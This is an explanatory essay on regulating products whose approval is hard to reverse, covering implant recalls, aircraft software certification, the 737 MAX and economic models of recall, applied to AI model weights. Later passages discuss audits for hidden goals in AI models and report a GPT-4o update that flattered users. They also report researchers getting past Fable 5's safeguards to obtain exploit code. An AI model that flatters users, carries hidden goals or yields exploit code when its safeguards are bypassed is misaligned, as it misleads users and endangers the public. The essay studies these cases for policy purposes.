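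The comparison makes the leads look somewhat safer than they were, because it counts only the deaths known so far for the leads but includes nonfatal complications for the operation. Doctors may have missed some deaths, and a lead that was intact in 2007 could break years later. But even if the true number of deaths had been 100 times higher, it would have been only 500, so the advice to leave working leads alone was almost certainly right.

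Medtronic used a software update to make fractures in its defibrillator leads (wires) less dangerous without surgery. The update, which many patients' defibrillators could take, looked for early signs of a break. According to advice that Medtronic issued in 2011, it gave 76% of patients with fractured leads at least three days' warning of inappropriate shocks. Doctors could then add a new lead, with or without removing the old one. The company still recommended no action for patients whose leads were working normally.

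### How doctors find the people with a faulty implant

These measures help only patients who can be identified. According to *An Analysis of Foot and Ankle Device Recalls*, when a manufacturer recalls an implant, it notifies surgeons, who search their records for the patients and explain the risk to them. This can fail if a surgeon has retired, a hospital has lost its records or the patient has moved. Some patients carry a card that identifies their implant.

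Device identifiers make it easier to find patients who have a faulty implant. A 2013 FDA rule requires most device labels to carry a code that identifies the manufacturer and model, along with details such as the batch or serial number if the label gives them. The code helps mainly when the hospital scans it into the patient's record, because the hospital can then look up everyone who received a faulty batch.

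A registry gathers such records from many hospitals. Australia's registry records each joint replacement and links it to any later revision of the same joint. It therefore shows how many people received a product and did not come to harm, a number missing from the FDA's reports of drug reactions. With that number, the registry could calculate a failure rate for the ASR XL and compare it with the rates for other hips, without waiting for a surgeon to suspect the design. It also lists the people who may need to hear about a recall.

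The manufacturers of the ASR hip and the Sprint Fidelis lead could not take back most of the units they had supplied, but they could keep the number of patients at risk from growing by supplying no more. Doctors could find many of the existing patients, monitor them and treat those whose implants failed. Regulators' acceptance of implants therefore shows that they can do without retrieval when these other remedies exist, but not that they would accept a product with none of them. Stopping supply works for implants because patients can't copy them, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can make more copies.

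### How a device can drift from the one that was tested

A predicate used for 510(k) clearance may itself have been cleared as equivalent to an earlier device, in a chain that goes back to devices on sale before 1976. Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ASR XL through 95 devices over more than five decades. The chain went back to three metal-on-metal hips that their makers had abandoned long before 2008 because they needed revision much more often than other hips. The ASR XL also combined three features that earlier devices had only had separately, so a predicate for each feature was no evidence that the combination was safe.

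*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes how a series of small changes can produce a device very different from the last one for which anyone supplied scientific evidence of safety. For example, suppose a reviewer accepts each new device if its failure rate is at most 10% higher than its predicate's. After ten such steps, the failure rate could be about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

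Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si surgical robot and found 50 devices in 15 FDA product categories, including operating tables and surgical gauze. They also cite earlier research on the ancestry of surgical robots, which found clinical data for only 7.3% of the clearances and no supporting data for 27.9%.

These findings do not show that the robot is unsafe, and some drift is progress. Hall points out that the FDA must assess how any new technology or use affects safety, and that it can demand clinical data or reclassify a type of device when new risks appear. The FDA could have asked for a trial of the ASR XL but didn't. A device that the FDA has ordered off the market cannot serve as a predicate, but one that its manufacturer has recalled voluntarily can, and most recalls are voluntary.

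Devices with premarket approval can drift too, because a manufacturer can change them by filing supplements to the original application, often with little or no clinical evidence. Dubin and colleagues cite studies in which the median number of supplements per device ranged from 6.5 to 50. They give the Sprint Fidelis lead as an example of a device recalled because of a change introduced through a supplement.

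### Approving software changes in advance

Medical software changes far more often than metal hip implants do. A company that sells a program for finding tumours in scans may want to retrain it every few months, and filing a full application for each significant update would be slow. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in a marketing application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will assess them. The agency reviews the plan with the application, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again.

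The FDA finalised its recommendations on change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and issued a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that these plans are available under both premarket approval and 510(k) clearance, and that some changes still require a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance isn't legally binding.

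For the tumour program, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner if the new version misses no more tumours than the approved one on a fixed set of test scans. Comparing every update with the approved version, not with the previous update, would prevent the gradual decline that a chain of predicates allows. Changing the program to detect a different disease would probably need a new application.

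The method relies on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly and to foresee which changes it will want. It also assumes that one company controls the updates, which is not true of derivative models. People make these by modifying published weights, and the result may differ greatly from the model the original developer tested.

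## How is aircraft software certified when its failure rate is too low to test?

Software does not wear out as a hip implant or a heart lead does. If a flight computer's program first fails after ten years in service, the fault has been there since somebody wrote or last changed the code, and only the inputs that trigger it are new. Some of these latent faults stay hidden for a very long time. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

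The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes a failure as "catastrophic" if it would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Each type of catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause one. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for manufacturers, defines "extremely improbable" as about once per billion flight hours or less often.

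The figure came from a rough division of risk. In the 1960s, British officials setting standards for Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems combined. They then assumed that an airliner had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of suffering a given failure in 30 years, and they thought the requirement reasonable because an airliner has many critical systems.

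### How long a test would take

If a program fails at a constant rate, the rule of three applies to its running hours just as it does to patients. To support a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the program would have to run for 3 billion hours without failing, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines would need 340 years. If the developer changed the code during that time, the test would have to start again, because the change might have introduced a new fault.

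In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this problem. They used a limit ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated that one machine would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 machines running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

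Testing faster than real time helps only if the software receives inputs infrequently. A program that receives one input a day could be tested on enough inputs to demonstrate the required failure rate in 1.3 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight control software receives ten or more inputs every second. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible. They say the main doubt is then whether the test equipment can be trusted, including the part that decides whether each answer is right.

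Developers can also extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the limit after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take an average of 340,000 years to appear (it matches the earlier figure by coincidence). For five other programs, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

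A third possibility is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the computers vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Engineers use the same reasoning for duplicate hardware. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes, so an input that makes one version fail is likely to make another fail too. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently.

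Using separate versions does make a system more reliable, but testing cannot show that it is reliable enough. Testers could try to measure how often the versions fail together, but these shared failures can also be too rare to observe. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the voting system would fail about three times in 10 billion hours. If it really failed once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still probably show no shared failures, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

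### How much a clean record should change someone's mind

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking how confident an observer should be after seeing a program run without failure. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its reliability, they derived a simple formula. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the program survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

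A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million.

Most observers do have some opinion beforehand, perhaps because they trust the developer. Littlewood and Strigini describe that opinion with two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the chance of surviving another *t* hours becomes

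((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*

They then asked what an observer must have believed before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the program has a 50% chance of running a million more without failing. In one of their examples (*a* = 0.11, *b* = 837.2), the observer gave it a 45.8% chance before the test, and in another, 49.9%. The test added very little, so nearly all of the confidence must come from other sources.

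A developer's past successes could also serve as evidence. If a method has worked on all *n* earlier projects, and the observer had no prior view of it, the chance that it works on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there would still be an 8% chance that the next program falls short. Even this estimate is generous, because nobody has measured whether the earlier programs met the one-in-a-billion limit, and the new one may differ from them in ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that adding this kind of evidence to a long test without failures justifies somewhat more confidence, but not enough to show that software meets such extreme limits.

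Their argument does not rule out measuring lower levels of software reliability. In 2011 they objected to readers who claimed they had set a fixed numerical limit, because the reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all.

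### What certifiers accept instead

The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems. It instead accepts "development assurance", which is evidence that the manufacturer specified, built and checked the system with suitable care. For software, manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. The FAA does not require DO-178C, and *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from the European aviation regulator EASA, also allows other methods if they ensure equivalent safety.

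The manufacturer first works out how serious the consequences of a software failure would be. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is Level A, and Levels B, C and D cover progressively milder consequences. The level determines which objectives the developer must meet and what evidence it must keep, so the most critical software goes through more checks for faults.

Next, the developer links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, one requirement might be that an engine's thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing, can deploy only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse thrust. A reviewer can trace that requirement to a few lines of code, and can also trace code back to requirements. The developer has to justify or remove any code that serves no requirement. This is a fairly good defence against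 hidden functions in ordinary software, but nobody can trace the billions of numbers in an AI model to requirements this way.

The developer then measures structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests have exercised. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The thrust reverser rule needs three tests, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false in turn. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations but can need as few as 11 tests. Measuring coverage can reveal untested code, but not missing requirements. For the most critical software, people other than the original developers must also do many of the checks.

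Formal proof can go further than testing for some properties. A proof that a program never divides by zero covers every input its assumptions allow, including inputs no tester would try. It can therefore show that a fault is absent, at least from the code. DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, a major part of the work on the standard went into three technologies that needed such supplements.

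However, a proof can contain errors, and it applies to a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings. If the description leaves out a way a sensor can fail, the proof doesn't protect against that failure. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the tools and engineers' experience with them had improved, but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

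### The gap between a good process and a known failure rate

None of these steps produces a failure rate. According to an earlier version of the standard, the available methods for estimating software errors did not deserve enough confidence to support numerical requirements. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that regulators required a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, adopted "some other, insufficient method of certification". Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had certified the Airbus A320, but according to *Design for Validation*, its head of avionics, Brian Perry, acknowledged limits to what it could establish "to a fully verifiable level" about the aircraft's software.

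Some engineers used Littlewood and Strigini's argument to defend the standard. They reasoned that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, regulators were right not to ask for a demonstration. This defense closely resembles the case against the no-hidden-goals standard. Littlewood and Strigini did not accept the engineers' reasoning. They thought regulators should refuse to approve such systems, approve them while admitting confidence is limited, or set a less demanding target and defend it openly as an acceptable risk.

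Careful reviews and proofs are evidence that a program contains no faults. If an engineer is 99% sure of that, there is a 99% chance that the program will never fail, however long it runs, which is more than any short test can show. But in the remaining 1% of cases the program has faults, and the engineer doesn't know how often they will cause a failure, so the 99% figure is useful but doesn't establish a failure rate of one in a billion.

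The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion figure since Concorde because the safety achieved in service remains acceptable. This service record is strong evidence that the whole system works well, but weaker evidence about any one program. If 5,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate 15 million hours annually. Two years without a failure would support a limit of one in 10 million hours, but supporting one in a billion would take 200 such years. The record also becomes available only after the regulator has approved the aircraft, and it may not apply to modified software.

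Other critics want developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The main claim might be that a flight computer is safe enough for passenger flights. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, would support it, such as that the tests reflect real flights and that a backup takes over if the main program stops. A reviewer can then see which assumption matters most and challenge it, which is harder with a long list of completed tasks. Ashmore warns that manufacturers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where they could have measured reliability. But writing a safety case does not produce missing evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that most such arguments combine their evidence informally and unconvincingly.

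Designers can avoid the problem by relying less on the software. Under guidelines for British nuclear plants in the early 1990s, designers were supposed to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that had to be safer than that needed a separate safeguard. On an airliner, the pilot is often that safeguard.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which made the nose more likely to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure that angle. If the sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots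 corrected it.

The FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures should have prevented this design. But Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, and the FAA allows failures in that category up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds, using an existing procedure for a tail control that moves by itself.

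US House investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that Boeing's simulations had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement, so many pilots didn't know it existed.

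The FAA's current guidance still allows manufacturers to rely on pilots in this way. It states that nobody can usefully put a probability on crew errors. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, a manufacturer may therefore count the correct response as "satisfactorily accomplished" in its analysis. It should first check with pilots and other specialists that the response is realistic. If it does this poorly, the analysis still treats the pilots as a safeguard that never fails.

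On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. An angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high, which caused MCAS, part of the flight-control software, to push the nose down repeatedly. The software did what Boeing had specified. The flaw was in the requirements, so tracing the code to them and testing every line would not have revealed it.

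Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling the problem to their flight manuals. In December it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing changed the software. The estimate assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft and that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15 crashes would be a rate of one per 29 million flight hours, about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

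The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. On the same assumptions, the chance of another crash among the roughly 350 aircraft then in service was only about 1% over the next four months, which may help explain the decision. But the estimate still depended on assumptions about how pilots would behave. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The pilots had cut power to the tail control, as the new instructions required, but at that speed they could not move it by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

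China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA did not ground the aircraft until 13 March, when satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site pointed to similarities with the Lion Air accident. Airlines then had 387 of the aircraft, and within days almost none were carrying passengers.

The authorities could act this quickly because they knew where the aircraft were and had power over them. Every airliner has a serial number and an entry in a national register, so regulators knew which aircraft to ground and whom to order to ground them. An airliner cannot legally fly without a certificate of airworthiness, and the airline needs a licence. A country could also close its airspace to aircraft registered elsewhere. An airline that wanted to disobey would have had trouble hiding an airliner and could not have copied one.

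The same control let regulators make the repair compulsory. Boeing's new software compares two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree too much. It also pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the controls. The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Airlines still had to install the software, change some wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers in each aircraft before returning it to service. They also had to retrain their pilots in simulators. Other regulators made their own decisions, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the 737 MAX until January 2023.

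Congress also changed the certification process in 2020 by telling the FAA to put more emphasis on how manufacturers document possible failures and the time pilots need to respond to them. The FAA included this in its 2024 guidance.

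## How much risk can an approver accept when a decision cannot be reversed?

Regulators could ground the 737 MAX within days, but DePuy could not take back most of its ASR hip implants. It seems reasonable for approvers to accept more risk with products they can easily recall. Economists have studied the limits of this reasoning.

### Approving a product in order to learn about it

In 2014, US and European authorities approved Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp. Six years later one of them, the US Federal Trade Commission, sued Facebook for anti-competitive behaviour. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, use the case to introduce the general problem that often nobody can tell whether an activity is harmful until it has started, and by then it is costly to undo.

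In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, a regulator allows or blocks an activity without knowing its effects. If the activity goes ahead, everyone learns the effects in the first period, and the regulator can then make the firm undo it at a known cost. They show that the regulator should always allow an activity whose expected effect is good, and should block one whose expected effect is bad only when undoing it would cost more than a certain threshold.

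Suppose a product is equally likely to do 1 unit of good a year or 1.2 units of harm, and people would use it for 11 years. On average it does 0.1 units of net harm a year, so a regulator that could never reverse its decision should refuse it. Now suppose the first year shows which kind of product it is, and withdrawing it does no harm. Approval still does 0.1 units of net harm on average in the first year, but it also gives an even chance of ten more good years, which adds 5 units of good on average. The regulator should then approve the product, and this remains true as long as withdrawal does less than 9.8 units of harm.

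The threshold rises if the later period is longer or the effects are more uncertain, because the regulator then gains more from learning what the effects are. In this model, uncertainty is therefore a reason to approve if the regulator can easily reverse the decision, although people often treat it as a reason for caution.

The model also shows that firms might abandon useful projects for fear that a regulator will later undo them, or deliberately make their projects harder to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that Facebook has begun integrating its platform with WhatsApp, which would make a break-up more expensive. An AI developer's choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights also affects how hard a release is to reverse, though the developer may have quite different reasons for the choice.

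*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) adds a period of testing before approval. The product is either good or bad. Test results, and later experience with an approved product, raise or lower the approver's confidence that it is good. The best policy has three cut-offs. The approver rejects the product if confidence falls below the lowest, approves it if confidence reaches the highest, and withdraws an approved product if confidence falls below the middle one.

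Suppose the cut-offs are 20%, 50% and 80%. An approver that is 60% confident in a product should order more tests if the product is not yet on sale, but leave it on the market if it is already on sale.

This result depends on the approver's power to withdraw the product, and the model assumes that withdrawal is free and complete. Without that power, the approver could not act on bad news after approval, so it should presumably demand more confidence before approving.

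Henry and colleagues also ask how to make a profit-seeking firm test and withdraw its products as society would want. If the firm captures all the benefits of a good product, making it pay for all the harm a bad one does is enough. But some products, such as vaccines, also benefit people who don't pay for them. Full liability for these products would lead the firm to give up on promising ones too soon, so the courts should be more lenient. If the wider benefits are large enough, it is best to drop liability and rely on approval and withdrawal, with standards low enough to encourage testing.

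They argue that actual regulation roughly fits this pattern. Liability is the main safeguard for ordinary products, while clinical trials are the main safeguard for drugs, which have large wider benefits. Aircraft are in between. Henry and colleagues consider aircraft certification lenient, partly because the 737 MAX took only 394 days from first flight to certification. That leniency was less dangerous because regulators could ground the aircraft.

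### How much stricter to be without recall

A calculation shows how much difference recall can make. Suppose a product has a probability *p* of containing a latent flaw. Each month, it yields a net benefit *b* if sound and does net harm *h* if flawed. People use it for *T* months. Someone discovers any flaw after *D* months, and a recall then prevents a share *r* of the harm that would have followed.

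A sound product yields *bT* over its lifetime. A flawed one does *hD* of harm before the discovery and (1 − *r*)*h*(*T* − *D*) afterwards. Approval breaks even when the expected benefit equals the expected harm:

(1 − *p*)*bT* = *p*[*hD* + (1 − *r*)*h*(*T* − *D*)]

Solving for *p* gives the highest chance of a flaw that the approver can accept:

*p* = *bT* / (*bT* + *hD* + (1 − *r*)*h*(*T* − *D*))

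Suppose a flawed product does 100 times as much harm each month as a sound one does good (*b* = 1, *h* = 100). People use it for 60 months, and a flaw takes three months to discover. These numbers are only illustrative, but they give the following results:

| Share of later harm that recall prevents | Highest acceptable chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17% |
| 95% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 0% | 1% |

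An imperfect recall is worth much less than a perfect one. If 5% of the later harm continues, the acceptable chance of a flaw falls by almost half. A recall that prevents half of the later harm is only slightly better than none, because the other half of the harm continues for 57 months.

When *r* = 0, the harm from a flawed product is *hT*, and the formula becomes *bT*/(*bT* + *hT*), or *b*/(*b* + *h*), which doesn't depend on the product's lifetime. With a perfect recall, doubling the lifetime to 120 months would raise the acceptable chance from 17% to 29%, because a sound product would do good for twice as long while a flawed one would still be stopped after three months. Without recall, the good and the harm would both double, and the acceptable chance would stay at 1%. How soon people abandoned an old open-weight model therefore wouldn't matter, as long as the benefits and harms ended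 together. If criminals kept using it after everyone else had moved on, the acceptable chance would be below 1%.

The approver can accept odds of one flawed product to five sound ones with perfect recall, but only one to 100 without recall. This 20-fold difference equals *T*/*D*, the product's lifetime divided by the time it takes to discover a flaw, and doesn't depend on *b* or *h*.

The approver can meet a stricter limit only with more evidence. Suppose it starts by putting the chance that an AI model has a hidden goal at 10%. An audit finds 58% of hidden goals, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, and never raises a false alarm. One clean audit would then lower the chance to 4.5%, two to 1.9%, and three to 0.8%. On the figures in the table, the approver could approve the model without an audit if recalling the model worked perfectly, after one clean audit if a recall prevented 95% of later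 harm, and after three if a recall were impossible.

The three audits would also have to be independent, which is unlikely. If one auditor misses a goal, others who use similar tools will probably miss it too, just as separate programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Repeating an audit is therefore a poor substitute for recall unless the auditors use very different methods.

### When the formula gives little help

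The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily and that somebody notices it quickly, but Vioxx stayed on sale for more than five years. If a product's lifetime were 120 months and a flaw took 60 months to discover, even a perfect recall would raise the acceptable chance of a flaw only from 1% to 2%.

Recall also does little if the worst harm comes at the start. Suppose a flawed product in the original example did 10,000 units of harm in its first week, on top of its monthly harm. The approver could then accept a 0.6% chance of a flaw with perfect recall and a 0.4% chance without it. A hosted model that helped someone start an epidemic would fit this description, because switching off the model would not stop the disease. A regulator that worries most about this kind of harm should be nearly as strict with hosted models as with published weights.

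The formula also needs a credible estimate of *h*. Without recall, the acceptable chance of a flaw is about 9% if *h* is 10 times *b*, 1% if it is 100 times *b*, and 0.01% if it is 10,000 times *b*. People who disagree that much about the harm will get very different answers. They could still agree that publishing the weights requires odds 20 times stricter than hosting does, but that helps little until they agree on a standard for hosted models.

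Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators can put probabilities on all the harms AI might cause, including some that perhaps nobody has imagined yet. But they warn against basing decisions on the worst outcome anyone can describe. A regulator that did so would refuse far too many products. They think it should also consider how people would respond if things began to go wrong.

### What waiting is worth

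An approver can also wait instead of approving a product or refusing it for good. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies this choice for natural areas that developers cannot restore after building on them. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It arises only if the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more.

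*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the argument as a two-period model. Suppose a developer would earn $10 million from developing a piece of land in the first period. In the second period, the development has a 75% chance of being worth $100 million and a 25% chance of doing $60 million of damage. Developing now is worth $70 million on average (10 + 75 − 15).

If the developer waits but learns nothing, it gives up the first $10 million and gets $60 million on average. If it learns the outcome while waiting, it can build only in the good case, and it gets $75 million on average. Waiting is then better, even though building at once would have been profitable on average. The information is worth $15 million, the difference between waiting with it and waiting without it.

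The size of the possible gain doesn't affect this choice, because a developer who waits can still collect it. Waiting is better whenever the expected damage it avoids (here $15 million) exceeds the first-period income it gives up (here $10 million). Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives a similar rule for businesses, which should commit to an investment only when delay costs more than the expected value of the information it would bring.

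In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Claude Henry (1974) considered a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. The break-even formula has the same weakness, because it compares averages and leaves out the option of learning more.

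Suppose an approver thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the product in the earlier example is flawed, and recall is impossible. This is below the 1% limit, and approving the product at once is worth 29.7 units on average. If a three-month study would reveal any flaw for certain, but shorten the product's useful life to 57 months, waiting for the study would be worth 56.7 units on average. The approver could wait up to about 30 months for such a study, half the product's useful life, before approving at once became the better choice.

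With perfect recall, approving at once would be worth 58.2 units, so the approver should not wait even three months. An approver that can't recall a product may therefore have good reason to delay approving it, even if it passes the break-even test.

If the approver learned nothing from the study, the delay would only reduce the value of approval, from 29.7 units to 28.2. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that people can get without developing a site and information they can get only by developing it. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down. If only development can supply the information, the case for some development is stronger. How much is needed depends on how quickly the information comes, and a few exploratory wells may be enough.

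In practice, regulators could learn about Trovan's rare liver failures only by approving the drug, which was tolerable because they could act on what they learned. A developer that publishes its weights may also learn things it could not have learned otherwise, such as how strangers modify the model, but it can use them only in decisions about later models. The main attraction of a staged release is that the developer could learn something while it can still decide whether to publish the weights, by inspecting the model or watching people use a hosted version first.

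Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes a precautionary principle in which society pays a premium to keep its options open while it gathers information. The premium could be too high, and Fisher and Hanemann accept that immediate, irreversible development is sometimes right even when waiting would bring information.

### The cost of saying no

Refusing or delaying a useful product also does harm, though it is harder to see. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked, and removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's decisions. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the average number of new chemical entities (drugs containing a chemical not previously on the market) fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70.

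The number of new drugs might have fallen even without the new law, so Peltzman built a statistical model from the market's behaviour before 1962 to predict how many there would have been. The model, which rested on only 15 years of data, predicted about 41 a year, nearly the same as before. He also found that the US market gained 1.13 times as many new chemical entities as the British market in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This makes a worldwide shortage of good ideas a less likely explanation for the fall.

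The law saved patients some money they would have wasted on poor drugs. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Peltzman estimated that waste on new drugs fell from $17.3 million a year before the law to $3.4 million after it. But patients lost much more in benefits because useful drugs never appeared. He estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

Critics called this slowdown the "drug lag". According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, another critical account, acknowledges that the FDA's defenders dispute the size of these effects and think that protection from unsafe and ineffective drugs far outweighs them.

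Peltzman's estimate does not settle that dispute, because he left the law's effects on drug safety out of the paper. He argued that buyers learn to avoid drugs that don't work, noting that the market share of the doubtful ones fell by about 13% a year. Buyers could not learn so easily about a rare or delayed harm, such as that caused by DES, a drug that the requirement he criticised might well have stopped.

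Delay can cause harm that is as irreversible as the harm from a bad approval. A patient who dies while waiting for a drug cannot benefit from its approval a year later. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, concludes that speeding up vaccine approval in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. An approver that considers only the irreversible harm from approval will therefore sometimes make the wrong choice.

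Refusing to publish model weights has drawbacks too, including the loss of safety research that requires direct access to the model. A developer can usually publish later, but the model may lose much of its value in the meantime if better models appear every few months. In the earlier example, it was worth waiting up to half the product's useful life for a conclusive study, which is only six months for a model that will be useful for a year.

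Even without recall, an approver in the example could accept a 1% chance of a flaw. If the true chance were 0.1%, refusing the product would lose an expected benefit of about 54 units. On this reasoning, the no-hidden-goals standard would make sense only if the possible harm were so large that no realistic benefit could outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Some people believe this about the most capable AI models, but they need to argue for it directly, because irreversibility alone does not establish it.

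Regulators may also delay approval for reasons unrelated to learning. In *Judged in Hindsight*, Malladi (2020) models officials whom others judge in hindsight and finds that a regulator facing unclear risks may limit or delay approval even when it expects no new information. An outsider could easily mistake this for prudent waiting. One way to tell the difference is to ask the regulator what it expects to learn, by when, and which result would lead it to approve.

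## Can anyone monitor, repair or recall a model after its weights are published?

In the break-even example, recall was worth most when a flaw was found quickly and nearly all of the later harm could still be prevented. For an AI model, the speed of discovery and the amount of harm that can be prevented both depend heavily on who holds the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have each withdrawn a hosted model from very many users within days of releasing it. Microsoft deleted a set of weights within hours of publishing them, but people are still downloading copies.

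### Two hosted models that their developers withdrew

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out its GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they received both changes without having to do anything.

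OpenAI had not caught the flaw before the launch. It had no specific test for flattery, and the results of its general tests looked good. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

This flaw was easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary conversations. A hidden goal might affect answers much less often, but a hosted model with many users would provide more chances to notice it. If 500 million people each sent one request a week, a behaviour that occurred once in 10 million requests would occur about 50 times a week. Somebody would still have to recognise it, which is difficult because a single slanted answer looks much like an ordinary error.

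Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 for a different reason, to comply with a US government order. After Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could not reliably check anyone's nationality, so it cut off all customers.

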